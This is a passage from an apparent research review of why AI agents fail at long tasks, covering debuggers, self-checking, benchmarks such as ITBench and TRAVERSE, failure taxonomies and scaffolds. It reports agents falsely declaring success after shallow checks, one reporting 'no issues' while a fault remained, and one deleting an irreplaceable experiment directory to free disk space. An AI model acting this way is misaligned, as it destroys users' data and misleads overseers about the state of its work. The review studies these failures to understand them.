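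Few agents are this forgetful, since they have a record of what they tried. But Cornacchia and colleagues saw agents repeat invalid tool calls that had already returned errors, including calls to tools that did not exist. Invalid calls made up 23% of all calls in failed runs and about 5% in successful ones. These agents used GPT-4o and o1, both from 2024.

### Checking without outside feedback

Sometimes no test or error message reveals a mistake, and the model can find it only by rereading its own work. Early models, such as GPT-4 in Kambhampati and colleagues' colouring test, were bad at this.

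For code, part of the reason is that early models often couldn't work out what a program would do. *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (Daxerer, Glock and colleagues, 2026) cites results from CRUXEval, a benchmark of Python functions 3 to 13 lines long, where earlier models predicted the output correctly for 46% to 81% of the functions. A model that misreads a function while writing it is likely to misread it again while checking it, so the check adds little. Running the function gives the model information that does not depend on its own reading.

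False alarms do further harm. If the agent also spoils a share $f$ of its correct steps by "repairing" them, its effective error rate is

$$e(1-r) + (1-e)f.$$

If an agent makes errors on 1% of its steps and repairs nine in ten of them, its 50% horizon is 693 steps. If it also spoils 0.5% of its correct steps, the horizon drops to 116. At 1% it is 63, which is worse than the 69 steps of an agent that never checks anything. Correct steps far outnumber wrong ones, so a self-checking agent must very rarely reject a correct one.

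Later models read code much better. Recent reasoning models predict 93% to 98% of the CRUXEval outputs without running the code, and the 2025 paper on intrinsic self-critique reported good results on planning problems. Self-checking is therefore much more useful than it was in 2023, at least for short, fully specified problems. But an agent still can't get missing facts by rereading its work, such as that the company's database is too old for encryption. An agent that has misunderstood the request may also approve work that does the wrong thing.

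### Giving an agent a debugger

A debugger pauses a running program at a chosen line so that the programmer can inspect its variables. *debug-gym* (Yuan, Moss and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Microsoft researchers, gave agents access to pdb, Python's standard debugger. In one example, a script crashes because it looks up a column called "Price" in a table that doesn't have one. The agent paused the program and printed the column names instead of guessing at them one by one, and found "prix", the French word for price.

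All the agents in the experiment could read files, rewrite code and run the tests, and some could also use pdb, the Python debugger. In one version, pdb became available only after five rewrites. Each agent had at most 50 steps and 10 rewrites per task. The hardest tasks came from SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real issues in open-source Python projects. The scores are averages over three runs.

| Model | Without pdb | With pdb from the start | With pdb after five rewrites |
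|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.1% | 17.2% | 23.6% |
| o1-preview | 10.7% | 30.2% | 30.8% |
| o3-mini | 8.5% | 22.1% | 19.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.2% | 48.4% | 52.1% |

With the pdb debugger, o1-preview's score almost tripled, but some of the gain may have come from the prompt. Only the agents with pdb were told to gather enough information before proposing a patch. All the agents could also read the tests that graded them, which SWE-bench normally hides.

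On 133 short programming exercises, the success rate of agents without pdb increased with the early rewrites but barely changed over the last few of the ten.

One run with Claude 3.7 Sonnet looks much like scientific debugging. The task was to repair a shopping-cart program, and one test expected a total of 10.225 to round to 10.23. After a first repair, the agent used pdb to check how Python rounds that number, then changed the rounding method. Agents using GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 found the main fault, which concerned discounts, but never passed the rounding test.

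In Xiang and colleagues' experiment, pdb made much less difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 43.3% of SWE-bench Lite without it and 44.3% with it. Their basic agent could already run commands and its own scripts. The basic debug-gym agent could look inside a running program only by adding print statements, and each edit used up one of its ten rewrites. That probably explains why pdb helped the debug-gym agent so much more.

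pdb also suits models poorly. It advances a line at a time, and each command requires another call to the model. Xiang and colleagues examined 191 tasks from the larger SWE-bench Verified set in which their agent tried pdb. It used the command for moving to the next line about ten times per task and gave up on debugging in 53% of the tasks. They then built a debugger that reports on a whole function call at once, including its inputs, its return value and the changes to its variables. The agent's score on SWE-bench Verified was 55.0% without a debugger, 55.8% with pdb and 63.8% with the new tool. The same model therefore repaired more faults when it got its evidence in a more convenient form.

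Those experiments used models from 2024 and early 2025. In October 2026, Daxerer and colleagues tested OpenAI's Sol 6.1 and Luna 6 and the open model Qwen 3.8. They planted 610 faults in 144 short Python programs, each by changing one line, such as turning a minus into a plus. Given the code and a description of what it should do, the models named the faulty line in 98.2% to 99.9% of attempts without running any code.

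The models might have remembered the original programs, which had been public for years. The researchers therefore rewrote the programs without changing their behaviour, by renaming variables, adding useless code or restructuring loops. Accuracy fell only slightly, to between 96.7% and 99.9%. In earlier research on older models, similar rewriting made them miss 78% of the faults they had previously found.

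Encouraging the models to use a debugger removed about 60% of the remaining errors that Luna 6 and Qwen 3.8 made on the rewritten programs. But the three models used 15 to 27 times as many tokens, and Sol 6.1 gained nothing. When the models could choose, they used the debugger in at most 6.2% of runs. Sol 6.1 and Qwen 3.8 usually wrote a short script to run the program, while Luna 6 mostly just read the code. With tools optional, Qwen 3.8 still got all of the benefit it got from encouraged use, and Luna 6 got most of it.

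This test covers only locating a fault, and under easy conditions. The median length of the original programs was 8 lines for the easy problems and 19 for the hard ones. The prompt told the models that there was exactly one fault and described the correct behaviour in detail. An agent working on the invoice service has neither piece of information, and the service may contain two faults, one hiding the other.

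Some of the rewriting wrapped conditions in double negatives, which are odd but harmless. Luna 6 and Qwen 3.8 then missed a few faults that they had found before, and in about 70% of these new errors they blamed a double negative, although such conditions made up less than 8% of the lines. This could be a weakness in larger programs, because old repositories contain plenty of strange-looking code that works.

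### Faults in running systems

When an online service fails, the evidence may be scattered across many programs and a huge number of log entries. AIOpsLab is a platform for testing agents on such failures. It includes about 40 faults in applications built from microservices, small programs that call one another over a network. Cornacchia and colleagues gave their agents a deliberately vague instruction to check whether an application had any problems and to list three suspected services, so the agents had to notice a fault as well as locate it.

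The researchers ran each agent five times on each of four problems. On the two problems with slow performance, an agent using o1 ranked the right service first in 30% of runs when it worked from the raw data. Adding tools that summarised the data raised this to 85% and cut the cost per run from 79 cents to 16. On the two configuration problems, it was right every time with or without the added tools. With those tools, an agent using GPT-4o improved from 50% to 65% on the performance problems but dropped from 100% to 80% on the configuration problems.

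Four problems are too few for firm conclusions about small differences, but o1's gain on the performance problems is large. The researchers attribute it mainly to the model having less text to process. If they are right, the agent had been missing the cause because it couldn't pick it out of the data, rather than because it couldn't understand it.

Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (2026), a version of IBM's ITBench benchmark, tests agents on 59 recorded incidents from systems run with Kubernetes, software that starts, stops and connects the parts of an online service. The agent searches alerts, logs and configuration files, then names the components that caused the incident. In one incident, users can't reach an application's front end. The alerts show when the trouble began, the logs narrow it down to front-end traffic, and the configuration files contain a network rule that blocks the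 front end's ports.

An agent that misses any of the true causes gets zero for that attempt. If it finds them all, its score is the percentage of the components it named that were true causes, so an agent that names both true causes and two other components gets 50%. When the benchmark appeared in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 46%. By late November, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* page showed GPT-5.6 Sol in the lead with 56.2%. GPT-6 Astra took the fewest turns of any model, about 13 per task, but did not place in the top three.

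Longer investigations did not produce better answers. In the May results, GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns per task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 and scored only 30%. According to Artificial Analysis, models that investigate for too long tend to list symptoms as causes, or to blame the software the testers used to create the fault. The headline score doesn't distinguish between an agent that missed the cause and one that found it but also named too many other things.

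The incidents are also recordings, so an agent can't restart a service or change a setting to see what happens. The benchmark tests how well agents locate faults and form hypotheses from existing evidence, but it leaves out experiments, repairs and confirmation. Good troubleshooters rely heavily on experiments, so agents may do better on a live system than on this benchmark, though they could also damage the system.

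### Declaring the fault repaired

*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) examined 310 recorded runs on ITBench incidents using MAST, a list of 14 failure patterns based on more than 1,600 earlier runs of various agent systems. The patterns include repeating steps, losing track of the conversation and stopping too early. Recall in the table is the average share of true causes that the agent found. Unlike the ITBench-AA score, it is not reduced when the agent also names components that did not cause the incident.

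| Model | Recall | Failure patterns per failed run |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.5% | 2.6 |
| Kimi K2 | 28.6% | 4.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.4% | 5.3 |

Sebin and colleagues say that Gemini usually failed because of one isolated problem, while in GPT-OSS-120B a small early error often led to others. The ranking supports such a difference, but Gemini's failures still averaged 2.6 patterns, so its problems were often not isolated. GPT-OSS-120B lost earlier parts of the conversation in 24% of its runs and could forget which alerts it was supposed to investigate. Kimi K2 often worked out the right next step and then ran a different command. In about a quarter of its failed runs, it left the main task, typically to debug its own investigation scripts after a minor error.

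Some of the patterns are harmless. More than 90% of Kimi K2's successful runs contained repeated steps, since checking the same measurement again is a normal way to see whether a service is recovering. Gemini repeated steps less in its failed runs than in its successful ones, so it may sometimes have stopped investigating too soon.

Incorrect verification, in which an agent declares success without properly checking the result, was the best predictor of failure across the three models. It was 52% more common in Gemini's failed runs than in its successful ones. Sebin and colleagues call it fatal in one part of their article but list it among the recoverable patterns in another. It also predicts failure partly because a run that ends with a wrong diagnosis has, almost by definition, passed a bad check, even if the original mistake came much earlier. A better check would have exposed the error,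 but the agent would still have had to find the right cause.

They recommend that the software around the model require evidence from a tool, such as a cleared alert or a healthy measurement, before the agent may stop. This would prevent many false claims of success, but it depends on choosing the right evidence. In one of Cornacchia and colleagues' runs, a service had stopped because its configuration set the number of running copies to zero. The agent noticed this, started one copy and reported no issues. A health check would have passed at that moment, but the configuration was still set to zero, so the service would stop again the next time someone redeployed it.

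## Where failed agent runs go wrong

Researchers can also look for the weak ability in the records of failed runs. METR's 2025 paper on time horizons made an early attempt, sorting about thirty failed runs from each of GPT-4 and o1 into types such as poor planning, faulty mental arithmetic, giving up too early and repeating an action that had already failed. GPT-4 often repeated failed actions, while o1 seldom did but often gave up too early. About sixty runs by two old models are a poor guide to today's agents. Later studies cover thousands of runs, but each still depends on a person's or a model's judgment of what went wrong.

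### Marking the first mistake

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined 2,518 agent runs. In 1,851 of these, agents worked in a computer terminal on tasks from the TerminalBench benchmark. In another 565 they tried to repair real software faults from SWE-bench and its variants, and in 102 they analysed biological data from BixBench. The terminal and software runs came from existing collections and used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and three open models, so those results describe agents of 2025.

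Each step of a run consists of a thought, an action and the observation that comes back. Annotators marked a step as wrong if it met three conditions:

1. It committed the agent to something, so merely reading a file never counted.
2. It was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time.
3. It led the task away from any path that could still solve it.

The first mistake is the earliest such step. In the invoice repair, replacing `timeout` with the new name is not a mistake, because there has been no sign yet of the encryption fault that will stop the service next.

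Two people marked each run independently, and a third settled disagreements. Rahman and colleagues measure agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is how often the annotators agreed and $p_e$ is how often they would have agreed by chance. Kappa was 0.77 for whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 for which step it was. If chance alone would have produced agreement on half the runs, 0.77 means that they agreed on about 88%. For the science runs, the annotation program also displayed suggestions from a model, which may have pushed both people towards the same answer.

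Taken literally, the third condition would make recovery impossible, since no path to a solution would remain. Rahman and colleagues nevertheless allow a later step to offset a mistake, so annotators must have judged for themselves how far off course a step had to lead. The paper is still a draft, with some results left blank. It gives the number of runs as 2,620 in one place and 2,518 in others, and its recovery rates for software runs range from 72% to 76%, so small differences in its figures mean little.

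### Recovery and noticing

The paper's counts imply this division of the runs:

| | First mistake marked | No single mistake marked |
|---|---|---|
| Task solved | 343 | 808 |
| Task failed | 779 | 588 |

Agents recovered, meaning they still solved the task, in 343 of the 1,122 runs with a mistake (30.5%). In 38.5% of those runs, the agent never acknowledged the mistake in its written reasoning. When agents did notice a mistake, it was usually because they saw an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught the mistake in only about one run in seven.

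Agents recovered in 72% of the software runs with a mistake but only 19% of the terminal runs. The average was low, at 30.5%, because terminal runs made up 829 of the 1,122. Yet software agents missed their own mistake 76% of the time, while terminal agents usually noticed theirs.

Rahman and colleagues attribute this to the feedback each environment gives. Suppose a software agent edits the wrong function and treats the edit as correct. A test then fails, and its output shows which function returned a bad value, so the agent changes that function and the test passes. The agent recovers this way without recognising that its earlier edit was a mistake. An agent setting up a server in a terminal may see that the server doesn't respond and acknowledge that something is wrong. This doesn't help it much if nothing shows which of its last twenty commands was at fault, or whether its next attempt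 is any closer to working.

This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly. Terminals print error messages too, and failing runs on the terminal tasks may have been harder to rescue. A direct experiment would give agents the same tasks with and without informative tests. Rahman and colleagues describe their findings on recovery, noticing and differences between domains as preliminary.

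Within each kind of task, agents that noticed a mistake recovered about as often as agents that didn't. Software agents recovered in 76% of runs either way, and terminal agents recovered in 18% of runs when they had noticed and 16% when they hadn't. These agents seem to have been held back by the later stages of troubleshooting, such as finding the cause and confirming the repair. But serious mistakes may be both easier to notice and harder to repair, which could hide a real benefit from noticing.

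The measure of whether agents noticed their mistakes is also uncertain. A language model judged this from the agents' written reasoning, and an agent can react to a mistake without writing that it made one. OpenHands, one of the scaffolds used in the software runs, doesn't record the agent's thoughts at all. Unless the researchers left those runs out, some of the software agents' apparent failures to notice mistakes may be due to missing text.

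Rahman and colleagues call the combination of not recovering from a mistake, not noticing it and carrying on regardless the "failure signature" of long tasks. Among runs with a mistake, the agent did not recover in 69.5%, did not notice in 38.5% and carried on in 72.6%. If these were unrelated, all three would occur together in about 19% of those runs. They did so in only 13.7%, probably because the software agents that overlooked their mistakes often recovered. The combination therefore describes one type of failed run better than failure in general.

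First mistakes also cannot explain the 588 runs in the last cell of the table, which make up 43% of all failures, because no single step took those runs off course. Some may have failed through a series of weak decisions, each defensible when the agent made it.

In 84.1% of the failed software and terminal runs, the last step looked correct on its own, which Rahman and colleagues call silent failure. Judging from the paper's counts, about half of these silent failures are runs without a marked mistake, whose last step counts as correct automatically. Even so, a person who reads only the end of a failed run will usually find no sign of what went wrong.

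An agent can also do harm in a run that is scored as solved. One agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark still scored the run as solved. Such cases were rare. Between 3 and 14 of the solved runs included an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which of two models judged them.

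### The kinds of mistake that start a failure

Rahman and colleagues sorted 6,967 agent mistakes into ten families and separated new mistakes from those that followed from an earlier one.

| Family | Share of all mistakes | Fresh mistakes within the family |
|---|---|---|
| Action, such as an invalid command | 45.1% | 35% |
| Planning, such as a strategy that can't work | 24.0% | 46% |
| Reasoning, such as a false assumption | 10.8% | 69% |
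| Tools and environment, such as a missing installation | 6.9% | 75% |
| Six smaller families | 13.2% | 19% to 74% |

Faulty actions are the most common mistakes, but about two-thirds of them follow from an earlier mistake. If an agent wrongly believes a program is installed and then issues five invalid commands, that counts as one mistake about tools and environment and five action mistakes. Reasoning and planning together account for 46% of first mistakes, while action accounts for 24%.

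This gives some support to the idea that agents fail because they plan badly, but less than it seems. Reasoning and planning together are the largest source of first mistakes, but at 46% they are not a majority. That figure also counts reasoning mistakes, while the bottleneck claim is that agents already reason well enough and fail at planning. The figures in the table work out to about 1,100 fresh mistakes in action, 770 in planning and 520 in reasoning, so planning exceeds action only when reasoning is added to it.

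People decided which steps were wrong, but Gemini 3.1 Pro classified each mistake by type and as fresh or inherited. Gemini 3.5 Flash repeated the classification as a check. The two models agreed moderately on the family of mistake (kappa 0.66) and on whether it was fresh or inherited (0.64), but much less on which of the 88 exact types it was (0.30). Rahman and colleagues therefore say they draw no conclusions from exact types, yet they also report that the most common mistake is a flawed strategy, which is an exact type. Both models are from Google, so they may share errors that comparing them can't reveal.

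### Whether one mistake causes the next

Rahman and colleagues conclude that mistakes spread from one step to the next. In software runs, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one, about 14 times as often. In terminal runs, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%, about an 11-fold difference.

However, a mixture of easy and hard runs can produce the same pattern even if no mistake ever causes another. Suppose that an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong in nine runs out of ten and half of its steps wrong in the tenth, always independently of the step before. The average error rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 5.9%. Nearly all the wrong steps belong to the hard runs, so the chance that another wrong step follows one is

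$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.01^2 + 0.1 \times 0.5^2}{0.059} \approx 43\%.$$

After a correct step, the chance is only about 3.6%. This twelvefold difference is close to the one in the software runs, even though no errors spread here.

Errors surely do spread to some extent, since the experiment with planted errors in a running sum showed that earlier mistakes can cause later ones. Comparing steps within a single run gives a better estimate of the size of this effect in agents, because the task's difficulty stays the same. Wilson Lee (2026) did this in *Capable but Unreliable* with about 7,000 runs from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models each attempted 108 office and programming tasks three times. For each task, Lee listed the tools that most successful runs had used. Calling a tool outside this list raised the chance that the next call would also be outside it by 22.7 percentage points from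 a baseline of 18.1%, which is a little more than double and far less than a factor of 11 or 14.

The two measures aren't equivalent, because an unusual choice of tool may be harmless, and an agent can call the usual tool with the wrong input, which Lee's method wouldn't detect. Still, Lee's result suggests that much of the difference in the other study came from the tasks or the agents rather than from the spread of mistakes.

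Lee also compared successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task. Both outcomes occurred in 22.5% of model-task combinations. The two groups were about equally close to the usual tools up to the halfway point, and a clear gap appeared only in the last quarter. Lee infers that these agents drifted off course gradually rather than making one early mistake.

This fits the 588 failures without a single decisive mistake. It fits the other runs less well, although their first mistake doesn't always come early. Among the runs Rahman and colleagues chose for their benchmark, those with a mistake typically had it at step 7 of 24 in terminal tasks but at step 14 of 23 in software tasks. An early wrong assumption can also go a long time without affecting which tools the agent chooses. An agent that misunderstands the invoice service's database might read the same files and run the same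 tests as one that understands it.

### Finding the mistake automatically

If a program could find the first mistake in a run, people would have less to read, and an agent could go back to the step before that mistake. Rahman and colleagues built the TRAVERSE benchmark to test how well models do this. It contains 1,423 of their annotated runs, with 44,341 steps in total. They gave each run to six models and asked for the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if there was none.

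| Model | Exact step, software | Exact step, terminal | Within three steps, software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 29.9% | 45.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 32.3% | 48.7% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 22.7% | 32.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 27.7% | 31.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 32.2% | 30.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 24.6% | 17.3% |

No model found the exact step in even a third of the software or terminal runs. GPT-5.5 found it in 63.2% of the science runs, which are much shorter. People don't always agree on the step, so 100% isn't a realistic target, but the models scored far below the level of human agreement. The test didn't include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

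The models did better at deciding whether a run contained a mistake at all, although the scores flatter them. The paper uses F1, which combines recall, the share of faulty runs that a model flags, with precision, the share of flagged runs that really are faulty:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

GPT-5.5 had the best F1 at detecting faulty software runs, at 69.9%. But 306 of the 600 software runs were faulty, so flagging every run without reading it would give 51% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 67.5%. On terminal runs, flagging everything would give an F1 of 85.7%, against 88.2% for the best model. On software, GPT-5.5 flagged too many runs, catching 82% of the faulty ones but raising many false alarms, while Claude Opus 4.6 flagged too few, catching only 32%.

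Rahman and colleagues then trained Scout, a small model based on Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, to label every step of a run as correct or wrong. Scout first learned to imitate explanations that Gemini 3 Flash had written using the human labels. It then wrote its own analyses, and reinforcement learning rewarded those that matched the labels.

The reward had to prevent an easy way of cheating. Most steps are correct, even in a failed run. If $R_c$ is the share of correct steps that Scout labels correctly and $R_i$ is the share of wrong steps that it catches, then calling every step correct gives $R_c = 1$ and $R_i = 0$. The average of the two would be 0.5 for a model that had caught nothing. Scout's reward for a run with a mistake is instead

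$$r = 0.7 \, R_c R_i + 0.3 \, v,$$

where $v$ is 1 if Scout's verdict on the whole run is right and 0 if it isn't. Calling every step correct now earns nothing.

The paper reports that Scout located mistakes better than the much larger models, including on science runs, which were not in its training data. The researchers also used Scout to choose among several attempts at the same task, keeping the one it rated most likely to be correct.

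| Benchmark | Single attempt | Chosen by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Chosen by Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 81.8% | 84.3% | 90.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.6% | 75.8% | 78.0% |
| BixBench | 50.1% | Not given | 53.2% |

The gain on Terminal-Bench is large in percentage points but amounts to only seven or eight of the benchmark's 89 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the single-attempt figure is for Claude Opus 4.6, but Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 76.8% alone, so Scout beat the best single agent by 1.2 points. Scout had also trained on runs from earlier or related versions of these two benchmarks, and familiarity may have helped. The smaller BixBench gain is the better guide to how Scout would do on new kinds of work.

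Running a task several times and keeping the best attempt discards the bad runs, but it doesn't make any one agent better at recovering. A company could let an agent repair five copies of its invoice service and keep the best, but it couldn't do the same with a step that affects the outside world, such as sending the invoices.

### Longer tasks

Another way to find the weak ability is to lengthen a task and see which mistakes become more common. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) set out to do this in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* with the HORIZON benchmark. They lengthened tasks on websites, in operating systems, in databases and with simulated robot arms by inserting extra steps or joining several tasks into one. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 produced more than 3,100 runs.

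Success rates fell steeply as tasks got longer. GPT-5-mini succeeded 92.6% of the time on the shortest robot tasks, then 40.7%, 25.9% and 7.4% as length increased. Joining independent tasks would not by itself cause such a large drop, since an agent with a 92.6% success rate on each of five tasks would complete all five 68% of the time. But these agents had to write the whole plan before the robot moved and got no feedback while it ran. For the website and operating-system tasks, the researchers also started with tasks GPT-5-mini had already solved, so its success rate was likely to drop somewhat on any new attempt.

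Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory errors become dominant as tasks lengthen. Their published breakdown doesn't establish this, because it divides failures by domain, not by task length. We can't tell whether the share of planning errors rose without knowing the mix of errors on short tasks.

Their definition of a planning error is also very broad. It covers bad sub-plans, such as deleting a backup before copying the data, and single wrong actions under a good plan, including syntax errors and wrong command options. Rahman and colleagues count these as action mistakes, and they are classed as execution errors in this report. A language model assigned the labels and agreed closely with one human expert (kappa 0.84), but on only 40 runs. Two human experts who labelled a set of 40 runs agreed less well with each other (kappa 0.61).

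### Steps that nothing prompts

*ASIWorld* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, in a survival game for seven hours. All the models used the same scaffold. Each controlled a character that had to eat, make tools, fight and build a house, and the model could write programs to play for it.

Nearly all the agents eventually recovered from explicit errors. Every character that began to starve found food. Every agent that tried to build on unsuitable land found a valid site, although Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro was rejected 468 times first. All but one of the agents that ran short of materials or lost a fight later succeeded at the same kind of activity.

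The agents did worse when no error message prompted the next step. The game's housing guide explains on one page how to build a 37-piece house and how to fit a lock to its door. The lock takes two units of wood and one of stone. Five agents completed all 37 pieces after hundreds of trips for materials. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder then fitted the lock, but GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 moved on to other things as soon as the game's counter reached 37 of 37. Most agents also went into dungeons without a full set of equipment, and 12 of the 14 filled no more than two of their five equipment slots.

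Lin and colleagues suggest that the counter kept agents focused on the pieces, and that they lost track of the lock because it had no counter. An agent repairing the invoice service could fail in the same way, by editing all fourteen calls to `connect` and never sending a test invoice. But five houses are very little evidence, and each model played only once. The agents were also free to choose their own goals, so the two that left their doors unlocked may have decided that a lock wasn't worth the effort.

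The high recovery rate can't be compared directly with the terminal agents' 19% because the two studies count different things. Lin and colleagues count an agent as recovered if it gets past one obstacle at any time in seven hours, however many attempts it needs. Rahman and colleagues require the agent to solve the whole task. In the game, agents also get clear notice when an action is rejected, and the models are about a year newer than those in the terminal runs. Both studies still suggest that agents correct themselves much less reliably when nothing outside them signals a problem.

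### What counts as a planning error

The studies disagree about where planning ends and other abilities begin. *TRACE*, a paper by Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, analysed around 10,000 runs by seven models on four benchmarks and found that certain failures recur across benchmarks and model families. It divides failures into three groups: "action–plan failures", which put planning and action under one label; failures to monitor progress; and failures to evaluate the outcome. The last two groups concern checking, which is closer to troubleshooting than to planning.

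*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) divides failures into reasoning, control flow and action, with no class for planning. *AgentRx* (2026) splits what others might call planning errors into two types. In one, the agent has the right goal but departs from its plan by skipping or adding steps, which is strictly an execution error. In the other, it misunderstands the user and pursues the wrong goal.

The same event can therefore support different conclusions, depending on who counts it. *TRAIL* (2025), one source of the runs that Rahman and colleagues used, is a set of 148 annotated runs with 841 errors. It files repeated tool calls under planning and coordination. Other schemes put an agent that keeps repeating a failed action elsewhere:

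| Scheme | Where a repeated failed action belongs |
|---|---|
| METR's 2025 list | A type of its own |
| *TRAIL* | Planning and coordination |
| Rahman and colleagues | Action |
| Wang and colleagues | Accumulated errors from earlier steps |
| *Diagnosing with Insights* | Control flow |

By the definition used here, an agent that does the right things in the wrong order has made a planning error, but Rahman and colleagues classify this as an action error. They classify a planned step whose preconditions don't hold as a reasoning error, although in classical planning such a step makes the plan invalid. Moving these two types into the planning family would raise its share without any change in what the agents did.

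Studies also differ in which mistakes they count. *Aegis* (2025), which analysed 142 failed runs, records the first part of the task that an agent failed to complete. It leaves out errors that the agent corrected without harm, so its data can't be used to calculate a recovery rate like the one in Rahman and colleagues' study.

Under a stricter definition, a mistake is decisive only if the run would have succeeded without it. *AgenTracer* (2025) proposes testing this by replacing one action in a failed run with a perfect one, then rerunning everything after it. Rahman and colleagues marked mistakes without rerunning anything, so they can't tell how many of the 779 failed runs with a mistake would have succeeded without it. Rerunning them with only the faulty plans replaced, and then with only the faulty actions replaced, would come much closer to measuring which ability holds agents back,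 and the result would depend less on how each mistake is labeled.

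## What an agent scaffold can and cannot supply

A weakness in the model doesn't have to hold an agent back if the software around it can compensate. The bottleneck claim assumes that scaffolds can't compensate for weak planning and troubleshooting. The first popular agent seemed to support this assumption, because it had several parts of a modern scaffold and still got very little done.

### AutoGPT's loop, memory and task list

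In AutoGPT, GPT-4 broke a goal into tasks, put them in order and carried them out, with plug-ins for browsing the web. AutoGPT stored a record of the work outside the model, so GPT-4 could review its progress, add tasks and reorder the list.

AutoGPT often lost focus, repeated itself and left work half finished, and users had to watch it in case it got stuck in a loop. The favourable reports mostly described jobs such as market research, which GPT-4 could largely do without AutoGPT. The scaffold stored the task list, but GPT-4 still decided which tasks belonged on it and whether each was finished, so running GPT-4 repeatedly gave it more chances to make those decisions badly.

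Some observers in 2023 expected looping to be easy to fix, and they were right about the simplest loops. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold that counts consecutive tool calls with identical inputs and, after enough of them, inserts a reminder to change course. An agent that keeps retrying a command that cannot work, but changes one option each time, would not trigger the reminder.

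### Six parts and how they fail

| Part | Lack it addresses | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action loop | A model alone produces text and never sees the result | The agent repeats a failing action until its budget runs out |
| Written plan | The agent loses sight of its goal or of later steps | The plan rests on wrong guesses, or the agent ignores it |
| Memory and summaries | The record outgrows the context window | A summary drops a fact that matters later |
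| Separate planner and worker | Details of the work crowd out the overall plan | The worker learns something that never reaches the planner |
| Tests and checkers | The model misjudges its own work | A wrong result passes, or a right one fails |
| Retries | A single attempt can fail by bad luck | Every attempt makes the same mistake, or the agent keeps the wrong one |

How a scaffold manages memory makes a large difference when the context window is small. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, gave an agent a window of only 20,480 tokens and 480 seconds per attempt on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. One version of the scaffold supplied the full conversation. The other shortened older tool results as the window filled and stepped in when the agent repeated itself or stalled. The agent completely solved 72 tasks with the second version and 43 with the first. Lewis changed the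 memory management and the interventions together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

Fan and colleagues tested larger context windows, from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Managing the record helped mainly by preventing runs from ending when the window overflowed, and the benefit shrank as the window grew. Their scaffold could also store the removed material for the model to retrieve, but the models rarely retrieved it, and the feature didn't improve their accuracy.

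The evidence for separating planner and worker is thin. Sompalle (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning from Action*, compared GPT-4o as a single agent with versions that split planning, execution and memory. With few irrelevant tools, the single agent scored slightly higher for planning, at 4.77 out of 10 against 4.63 for the full split. As the number of irrelevant tools rose from 6 to 25, the single agent's running time more than tripled, while the full split's rose by only 38%. But every version finished all its tasks, with only 15 per configuration, so the study can't show whether a split helps an agent finish jobs it would otherwise fail.

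### Better tools and a fixed procedure

SWE-agent, a system from 2024, tested another part of the scaffold. It gave the model commands for searching, viewing and editing files that suited a model better than an ordinary command line. The same model repaired more faults with these commands than with the command line.

Agentless, which appeared a few months later, did not let the model choose its own steps. A fixed program had the model find the faulty code and write several patches, then used tests to pick one. This approach rivalled the open-source agents of the time on SWE-bench Lite and cost less, so letting a model plan its own repair seemed to add little at that point.

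A fixed procedure works when every job needs the same steps. In the invoice repair, the encryption fault appears only after the first fix, so a program that finds one fault, patches it and stops would miss the second.

Whether better tools help depends on the model. Fan and colleagues compared ready-made file and search tools with a command-line-only interface. Models that were weak at the command line did better with the ready-made tools, while stronger models did well without them and cost much less to run. SWE-agent's developers have also moved towards a simpler design with mini-SWE-agent, which *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, describes as a minimal scaffold that leaves most of the organising to the model.

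### One model in several scaffolds

Some comparisons suggest that the choice of scaffold matters more than the choice of model. The position paper *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of tasks in SWE-agent but only 34% in a general-purpose scaffold. GPT-5 dropped from 46% to 12% with the same change.

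*ReCreate* (2026) compares five open-source agents, all using GPT-4o, on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. The best agent solved 147 tasks, and at least one of the five solved 184. Only 52 were solved by all five. *ReCreate* treats the 37 tasks that the best agent missed and another agent solved as failures that a better scaffold could fix. But a single agent run five times will also solve some tasks on one run and miss them on another, so part of that gap could be luck.

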